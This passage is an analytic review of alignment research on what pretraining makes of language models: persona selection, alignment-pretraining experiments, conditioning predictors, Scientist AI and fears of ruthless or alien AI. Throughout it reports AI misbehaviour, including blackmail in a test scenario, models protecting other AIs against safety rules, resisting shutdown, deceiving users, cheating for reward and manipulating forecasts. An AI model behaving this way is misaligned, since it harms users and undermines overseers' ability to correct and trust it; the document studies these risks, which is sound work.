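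Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the limits of the simulator. A character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the novelist doesn't know better. They suggest that Haiku had learned that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it tends to answer "no" to simple questions of this kind, but failed to combine the two. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because one can describe almost any strange behaviour as a badly executed persona. Correct predictions of results that would otherwise be surprising, as with the bird names, are therefore stronger evidence for the theory.

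### Whether anything besides the persona has aims

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the system could have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. At one extreme, the model is like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off (the "masked shoggoth", named after a monster in horror fiction). At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own.

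A third possibility, between these two, is that a simple mechanism chooses which persona to run. If developers trained a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a character who lies, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system would deceive users even though none of its characters was lying.

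Pretraining has already taught the model to represent many kinds of people pursuing many aims, and adapting one of them is probably easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. This is a reason to expect the persona to account for most of the goal-directed behaviour. However, some networks have learned to pursue goals from scratch, reaching superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to imitate. More extensive post-training could therefore make the theory a worse guide to the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues' impression is that this did not happen during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure it.

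Post-trained models usually behave like base models when their input isn't formatted as a conversation. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the words as part of a data file and continued the file. This is evidence against the view that the model is a creature that pursues its own aims whenever it can.

In one experiment, the prompt was an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide whether to give Claude a dice problem or a request to help poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that the Assistant prefers, while its base model gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that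 the model was writing as the user. The model itself may have acquired those preferences, or post-training may have made the Assistant's traits more likely in every character. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tries to distinguish a model that predicts its persona from one that simply is its persona. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 synthetic documents saying that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. A pure predictor speaking as Qwen should state the false belief, because that is what Qwen would say, whereas a model that simply is a helpful persona should use the true information.

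The model moderately adopted the false belief when it was a harmless error about biochemistry, and usually more under a system prompt that called it Qwen than under one that called it Claude. It adopted beliefs much less when they could harm a user. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them, it did not adopt the false belief. They concluded that the model behaves partly like a predictor but is mostly well described as being Qwen3, and called this a negative result. The model may also have treated its system prompt as an instruction to act like Qwen, which would produce some of the same differences.

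### Changing what the pretraining text says about AI

If post-training selects a persona that pretraining supplied, then changing how pretraining text portrays AI should change the assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They pretrained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text, a stage known as midtraining.

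The researchers trained one model on the ordinary pretraining mixture. They trained another on the same mixture with most discussion of AI removed, using a list of terms that flagged about 9% of the documents. They trained two more on the ordinary mixture plus synthetic texts, which made up about 1% of the total. These texts included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction in which an AI in a high-stakes situation behaved either badly or well, and they gave the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative.

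To measure the effect, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. Each question describes a situation and offers an AI assistant two actions. The misaligned action would help the assistant keep its goals, gain power or avoid shutdown. In one question, an assistant designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' specification or to the assistant's own values. Tice and colleagues drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic texts covered situations like those in these questions. They drew the other 1,503 from textbooks, and no synthetic texts matched them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

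| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% might mean only that the model had learned the answers, since it had read about 2,800 texts for each article question. The fall from 40% to 6% on textbook questions is better evidence, because the model had to extend what it had read to new situations. But one model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the new situations were not very different.

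The results for bad behaviour are much weaker. The added stories raised the misaligned share by only 6 points on article questions and not at all on textbook questions. Each model was tested with the two options in both orders, so one that chose at random, or always chose the first option, would score 50%. A score of 45% or 51% may therefore come from a model with little preference either way, and is not evidence of a malicious character. The filtered model's results suggest that ordinary discussion of AI makes the misaligned choice more likely, although the filter changed nearly a tenth of the training text.

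All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. Post-training had narrowed the gap between them from 36 points to 25. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it.

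Most of the benefit did not require a new pretraining run. Adding the positive texts throughout training gave a misaligned share of 13.2% after post-training, and adding them only in the last 1% gave 15.2%. The models with positive texts scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

The study is limited by its small models, single training run per condition and multiple-choice questions, and by the lack of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks in its post-training. In a further experiment, the positive texts did not protect models from emergent misalignment. Such protection might have been expected if the texts had given the models a firmly good character.

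### Attempts to extend the result

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, tested the same synthetic texts on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and left a third unchanged. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

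On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on text about AI usually scored about the same, and no worse than the unchanged one. In tests where the models worked as agents, all three had similar average scores. OpenAI suggests that any text on the subject may make alignment more salient to a model, however the AI in the story behaves. These results are evidence against the simple view that a model becomes whatever character its pretraining text describes, at least for this amount of text and for models that later undergo reasoning training.

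Other work is more favourable. Anthropic trained models on documents about the principles they should follow, then on simple conversations, and found that the models behaved better as agents in situations the conversations did not cover. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company also attributed Claude Opus 4's use of blackmail in an earlier test scenario mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil. This after-the-fact explanation is much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

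Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later training overrides the effect of such documents. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a fairness charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both methods gave the same answer. On new cases where the methods disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) instead favoured the cheapest crew, it followed the charter only 13% of the time.

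Bayes' rule predicts part of this apparent failure of the persona account. Examples that both characters would produce do not help tell them apart, so all the evidence in the fine-tuning about which character was acting came from the 164 conflicting examples. The rule does not explain why the model continued to endorse the charter in conversation about as often as before. Its statements about the character it was supposed to be no longer matched its decisions, which would not happen if one coherent persona governed both.

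### Simulation or a mixture of styles

A sceptic could accept most of these findings and still deny that models simulate anyone. They could say that a model has learned many styles, that cues in the prompt select among them, and that each style brings the phrases and opinions that usually go with it. This account fits the Onion example as well as simulation does, and the same is true of a model that gives nasty answers when it has to write them as a Python string.

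The two accounts make different predictions when a trait calls for behaviour that no text in that style has shown. A model simulating a character should act on that character's beliefs and desires in a new situation, whereas a model imitating a style can only continue its usual patterns. Marks and colleagues describe a simple 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without any examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, which required turning a description into behaviour rather than only continuing a style.

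Baines and colleagues found that this ability has limits. Their charter had seven clauses, and in one experiment the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. Documents about the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, well below its performance on the five demonstrated clauses. The gain shrank but did not disappear when the researchers replaced documents that showed those two clauses in use with documents that only described them. Much of the gain therefore came from the demonstrations, as one would expect if the model relied partly on familiar patterns.

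Another test is whether a simulated character admits ignorance. *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* cites reviews of nonexistent films that a model wrote in the voices of famously truthful characters. A faithful simulation of a truthful person would say that they had never heard of the film. The genre affected the output more than the character's honesty did, because text that starts like a review usually continues as one. A defender of the simulation view could reply that the prompt implied a world in which the film exists, so the example is suggestive rather than decisive.

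A stronger test would give a base model a new character with one unusual belief and one unusual aim, described in separate documents and never shown in action. The character would then face a choice where the belief and the aim favour a particular option only when combined. If the model picked that option, and switched when researchers edited the belief in its activations, a mixture of styles would be a poor explanation for its behaviour. Existing studies each supply part of this test, but the interventions mostly concern broad traits such as malice, and the work on beliefs used a post-trained model and changed only its training documents and prompts.

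## Which alignment claims follow from each reading

People draw several conclusions about safety from the fact that pretraining rewards prediction, but each needs a premise that does not follow from the loss. Some of these conclusions are reassuring and others alarming. One is that if a base model only simulates characters, the characters have aims and the model has none.

### A predictor with no aims of its own

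Janus compared a base model to the laws of physics, which have no goals. Base models' behaviour fits this comparison. Someone who had to predict the text of an unpublished manuscript might telephone the library that owns it, whereas a base model just outputs probabilities, even if it could describe how to make the call. This is weak evidence that base models lack goals, though, because a base model has no way to make the call.

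The loss depends only on the probabilities that a model gives to the training text, so it cannot determine what kind of system produces them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) lists several things a language model might be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator of people, an agent that tries to minimise its own loss, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. Suppose three networks give identical probabilities in every training context. One has no aims, one predicts well because it aims for a low loss, and one does so because it expects good predictions to get it deployed. All three have the same loss, so only inductive bias can favour one over the others.

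Researchers have argued about the same gap in reinforcement learning. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, holds that agents do not generally end up pursuing their reward. He thinks a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. On this view, if a developer rewards a robot for putting litter in a bin, training strengthens its habits of noticing litter and carrying it to the bin. Training strengthens a desire for reward only if that desire was already guiding the robot. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that received a reward only when it collected a coin, which always lay at the end of a video-game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

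According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argues, against Turner, that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Some algorithms search explicitly for actions with high reward, and a network trained by a simpler method may learn to do this internally. Turner's argument is also weaker for language models than for the robot. A network that starts from random parameters has no concept of reward, but a language model has already learned about rewards and AI training from text, so later training could strengthen thoughts about them.

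Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten argues that calling a language model "just a next-token predictor" is like calling a person just a predictor of sensations, because a description that fits one level of a system need not fit another. Evolution gave people brains that learn by predicting what they will see and hear next, and that learning produced the habits of thought people use to do sums or avoid tigers. For language models, AI companies correspond to evolution, and next-token prediction corresponds to sensory prediction. The network's own computations are a further level down.

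The comparison with people counts against the reassuring claim that a pretrained predictor has no aims, as well as against the dismissive claim. People learn largely by prediction, and they have aims. Those aims may come from hunger, pain and other parts of human biology that a base model lacks, but that is a separate argument. The reassuring claim depends on training favouring a mechanism without aims over an equally accurate one with aims. Nobody has proved that it does, but Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible because prediction is a simple objective, and they would use interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, to check for exceptions.

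Even if the premise is true, a model without aims can produce goal-directed behaviour. A discussion under *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the example of a base model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. If a program carries out the plan, the model's prediction leads to an action that serves a goal.

### Choosing what to predict

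Hubinger and colleagues propose making a predictor useful by controlling what it predicts. They treat a language model as predicting the output of a "camera", meaning the whole procedure that turns events in the world into training text, from people writing web pages to a program collecting them. To predict that output well, a model has to represent the events the camera records, so the proposal depends on both the world-modelling and simulation readings.

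A prompt acts as a statement that certain text exists. The model infers what sort of world would produce that text and predicts what comes next. A user who wants good research should therefore describe a situation in which capable people have written it. Hubinger and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the output was a claim that no single solution exists. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the output included a claim that the report contained a solution, but no actual solution. The method is limited because a prompt can specify what text exists but not whether that text is true, so a document that merely claims success satisfies the prompt.

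A more serious problem is that the best explanation for an impressive text may be that an AI wrote it. A record of an exceptionally strong chess game would have come from human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a chess program by 2022. Similarly, a model given a prompt that describes a research breakthrough has to estimate how likely it is that an AI made the breakthrough rather than people, possibly a dangerous AI that published the text to manipulate its readers.

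Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the existence of a dangerous superintelligent AI that would plant whatever text the prompt describes, and the prompt describes a piece of research. If people would produce that research with a probability of 1 in 10, the probability that the AI wrote it is about 1%. If people would produce it with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the probability that the AI wrote it is about 91%. In the second case, the model mostly predicts what a dangerous AI would write. This can cause harm even if the model is not superintelligent itself, just as a human expert doing their best to imitate such an AI would be a bad adviser.

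Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies. A prompt could describe a world in which a disaster has stopped chip production. This makes it less likely that anyone will build a dangerous AI, but one may already exist. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, but an AI could persuade people to write on its behalf. A user could split a problem into many modest requests. But if each request has a probability p of making the model predict a dangerous AI's output, and these chances are independent, the user should expect this to happen after about 1/p requests. Feeding earlier answers back into the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is even less likely to be human work.

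The most dependable remedy Hubinger and colleagues offer is to ask the model only for work that some group of people could plausibly have done. In limiting requests this way, they accept that conditioning cannot safely elicit abilities far beyond human ones. Developers already ask for results that people have long failed to find, as with Erdős's conjecture, and these requests come closer to the kind for which Hubinger and colleagues expect conditioning to fail. The claim that a predictor is safe if users condition it well therefore needs two premises, that the model is a predictor and that the text it predicts has a safe author.

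### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio proposes training a "Scientist AI" to estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true, rather than how likely people are to write them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) set out the proposal. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave a formal argument for its safety. They don't want to rely on ordinary pretraining because they think it plausibly teaches a model to imitate human drives.

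In this design, a program first rewrites the training text. It replaces a web page's claim that X with a statement that a particular source wrote X at a particular time. The model must then treat "X is true" as one possible explanation for why the source wrote it. The program records direct measurements and proofs as facts.

A disputed date illustrates the difference. Suppose that ten independent sources each give the right date 70% of the time, and that seven of them give date A and three give date B. A model that matches the text gives A a probability of 70%. If both dates were equally likely beforehand, the odds that A is correct are

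(0.7/0.3)^(7−3) ≈ 30 to 1

so a Scientist AI should give A a probability of about 97%. It would still predict that a new source might give the wrong date, but it would treat that as a different question.

The design relies on an assumption close to the compression reading. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour facts that explain many people's statements, because one such fact is more compact than a separate account of each statement. They say developers have to test this assumption. If it is wrong, the model could answer questions about what is true with what people usually say.

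A separate program would decide which answers to release. For each answer, the predictor would estimate how much releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. The program would withhold the answer if the increase exceeded a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that such a predictor could also check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deploying a software patch, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

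The main theorem in the 2026 paper gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most R times C. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, among predictors drawn at random before training. C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance is at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a predictor can cause planned harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for its effects on the world.

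The theorem is only as strong as those two arguments, and nobody has measured either number for a real system. The program that rewrites the text exists only as a list of requirements. The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, misuse by people, or the safety of agents that developers build on the predictor. The proposal is a reasoned case for training that differs from ordinary pretraining, and it gives little reassurance about existing language models.

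### Influence on the thing predicted

A forecast can change the event it predicts. If a trusted forecaster says that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Some people worry that a powerful predictor would exploit this effect to make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that the right training creates no incentive for this.

For a fixed collection of text, their reply is correct about the training signal. Let p be the distribution of the text and q_θ(x) the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to text x. If p does not depend on θ, a change in the parameters can lower the loss only by improving the predictions. If the model's predictions affected the text, p would depend on θ as well, and the gradient of the expected loss would gain a second term:

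gradient = E[−∇ log q_θ(x)] + E[−log q_θ(x) ∇ log p_θ(x)]

The first term improves the predictions. The second rewards changes that make hard-to-predict text rarer. Ordinary pretraining contains only the first.

In the bank example, the second term can favour an inaccurate forecast. Suppose the bank fails with probability 0.1 + 0.8q when the forecaster announces a probability q of failure. The only accurate forecast is 50%, because announcing 50% makes failure 50% likely, and its expected loss is 1 bit. If the forecaster announces 4%, depositors stay calm and the probability of failure is 13%, so the forecast is inaccurate, but its expected loss is only 0.66 bits. Announcing 96% makes failure 87% likely and has the same expected loss. A predictor that took its own influence into account would therefore prefer either of these forecasts to the accurate one, and would have no preference between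 calming the depositors and ruining the bank.

Training on a fixed corpus never rewards a model for using its predictions to influence outcomes, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that it never penalises this either. The corpus contains no case in which the model's own prediction changed the outcome, so training cannot teach the model how to handle one. The model might ignore its influence, or it might reason about it as human forecasters do in the text it has read. The claim that the model won't try to influence outcomes therefore needs a further premise, that it will generalise by ignoring its influence.

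A model's outputs can affect a later model's loss if they enter its training data. Suppose a tenth of the next corpus comes from the current model, which could write either ordinary prose with a loss of 3 bits per token or repetitive prose with a loss of 1 bit. The repetitive prose would lower the next model's average loss by 0.2 bits per token. But pretraining the next model adjusts only that model's parameters, on text that is already fixed, so it does not reward the current model for writing predictable text.

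That protection disappears if developers train or select a model using the effects of its own outputs. If they released several models, trained each one further on text it had influenced and kept whichever reached the lowest loss, they would be selecting for influence without intending to. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid choosing between saved versions of a model by their accuracy after release. In their design, the consequences of a released prediction can enter the data for a later training run, but not the run that produced the model. Reinforcement learning on the results of a model's actions deliberately uses the model's effects as a training signal.

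Recycled text also has effects that need no incentive. A later model trained on examples of predictions that changed events may learn to expect that its own predictions will do the same. It also has grounds to assign a higher probability to any given text being AI-written, which makes conditioning less reliable. Marks and colleagues add that each generation's text may contribute to a shared idea of what an AI assistant is, which later assistants draw on.

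Hubinger and colleagues discuss asking the model to predict a world in which nobody reads its answer, so that the answer cannot affect the outcome. They are pessimistic about this, partly because other AIs in that world might still anticipate the answer and act on it. Bengio and colleagues have the model forecast the result of each possible announcement. Where several announcements would prove accurate, a program separate from the network chooses between them by criteria that people can inspect. The chosen announcement still influences the outcome.

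### Human values from human text

On the persona selection model, an assistant is a character that post-training selects from those the language model learned in pretraining, so developers can hope to select a decent one. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, accepts part of this. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (2026), he argues that an AI can acquire impressive abilities in only two practical ways. It can imitate skilled people, which makes it no more ruthless by default than they are, or it can search for actions that bring about some result, which he calls consequentialism. He expects the second kind of AI to be ruthless by default, because an AI that searches for any way to score well will follow a rule against lying only when it would be caught breaking it.

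Byrnes thinks today's language models get their abilities mostly by imitation. His later post supports this with a made-up example in which a program that outputs random tokens would complete a task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, pretraining raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. Pretraining therefore doubles the probability 322 times, and reinforcement learning doubles it about 10 times. He also cites the early Bing chatbot of 2023, which behaved badly in recognisably human ways and, by his account, had no reinforcement learning.

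A commenter objected that some bits of information matter far more than others. Pretraining teaches a model which pastry a particular bakery is known for, which has no bearing on safety. A model's goals and habits of reasoning may take very little information to specify, and reinforcement learning may change those. The objection is a good one, because a small change to a model's goals can matter more than everything it knows. Byrnes replied that pretraining shapes goals too, but agreed that he couldn't work out from first principles how quickly reinforcement learning weakens this effect.

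He does expect it to weaken. He first argued in 2025 that imitation gives a model some niceness and reinforcement learning dilutes it. If language models go on relying on imitation, he thinks they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and a different kind of AI will reach superintelligence instead. If developers find a way to take language models that far, he thinks the added capability will have to come from consequentialism. In both cases, he expects the superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone finds a new technique to prevent it.

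To defend this, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and asks whether they could invent new sciences, as people did with no outside help. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he argues that only a test of results would stop errors from piling up. The influence of human text would fade over the centuries.

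The best reply came from a commenter, who argued that people also pursue results but are restrained by their social instincts. A model that imitated people closely enough might copy that restraint too. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate someone before or after a month of studying a subject, but can't imitate the learning itself in a way that carries over to new subjects. Whether that limit will last is an empirical question. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* was surprised that Claude Code had become so capable while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. But Byrnes notes that a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning has already caused obvious misbehaviour, which he considers a bad sign for models that receive more of it.

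The claim also doesn't specify which human values carry over. People who write text want to survive, protect their friends and win arguments. *AI Safety* suggests that imitation of human drives could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AIs, which served no user's goal. The same mechanism that might give a model human decency could therefore also give it a human wish not to die. In the pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues, the proportions of good and bad examples in the text mattered, so human authorship alone is not enough. The claim also needs the premises that training selects the better part of human conduct and that later training does not displace it.

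### An alien mind behind a human surface

The opposite fear is that a model's human manner hides an alien mind with purposes of its own. The main theoretical support for this is Yudkowsky's argument that predicting people is harder than being one, which suggests that a good predictor might think in ways that people do not. The fear also assumes that the trained network does think in such ways, and that thinking in those ways brings its own aims.

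Strange mechanisms are not enough to show that a model has alien aims. Claude uses a helix to track its position in a line of text, which sounds alien. But Alexander found research suggesting that the brain cells people use to track their location rely on high-dimensional doughnut-shaped structures, and nobody concludes from this that people have alien aims.

Reinforcement learning is a more likely source of unfamiliar aims than prediction. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) illustrates the difference with two chess programs that both output one move at a time. One predicts grandmasters' moves, and the other explores games and picks the move most likely to win, whether or not a grandmaster would play it.

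How much the pretrained model still matters depends on how far reinforcement learning can move away from it. Developers sometimes subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The model that does best on this combined objective gives an answer y the probability

q(y) ∝ q₀(y) e^(R(y)/β)

where q₀(y) is the starting model's probability and R(y) is the reward. Suppose that the starting model cheats in 0.1% of its answers and that cheating earns one point more than honest work. With β at 1, the share of cheating rises only to 0.27%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 96%. Under a strong penalty, the result is close to a reweighted version of the pretrained model, and Hubinger and colleagues treat this kind of training as another form of conditioning. Under a weak one, the reward largely determines the behaviour, and the pretraining objective says little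 about it.

Outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning the leading models receive. Byrnes cites a guess of 20% of training compute and says the share could be more than half. Share of compute is a poor measure of influence, because reinforcement learning adds far less information per hour of computing, but that information is directed at the behaviour developers want to change. Models' written reasoning is still mostly readable, which Byrnes takes as evidence that imitation dominates. A commenter replied that the reasoning could stay readable while the process that chooses each step changes a great deal.

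The persona-switching mechanism that Marks and colleagues describe could produce a drive that belongs to no character, such as one to keep users engaged. They also suggest that human-like characters may become a worse fit if developers train models on tasks that no person does, such as running hundreds of factories at once from raw sensor data. A model that learned its aims this way could be alien, but next-token prediction would not be the cause.

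As reinforcement learning makes up a larger share of training, the reassuring inferences from pretraining apply less securely to the deployed model. Even if a base model has no aims, has no reason to influence its data and has the manners of a decent person, the deployed model might differ in all these respects.

### What each reading supports

The table covers only the pretrained model and shows which claims would follow if each reading were true. "With premise" means that the reading supports the claim only if the premise in the last column also holds. The imitation column uses the strong form of that reading, in which a model learns only surface patterns. This form supports two of the claims outright, but it is also the form that Othello-GPT and the belief-state experiments count against most directly.

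| Claim | Compression | World-modelling | Simulation | Imitation | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pretrained predictor has no aims of its own | With premise | Unsupported | With premise | Supported | Training favours mechanisms without aims over equally good predictors that have them |
| Good conditioning makes a predictor safe to use | Unsupported | With premise | With premise | With premise | The text that the prompt calls for has a safe author |
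| A predictor has no reason to influence what it predicts | With premise | With premise | With premise | Supported | The training data is fixed, and the model ignores its influence in new situations |
| Learning from human text carries over human values | Unsupported | Unsupported | With premise | With premise | Training selects the better part of human conduct |
| Prediction yields an alien mind behind a human surface | With premise | With premise | Unsupported | Unsupported | The network predicts by non-human methods, and these come with aims of their own |
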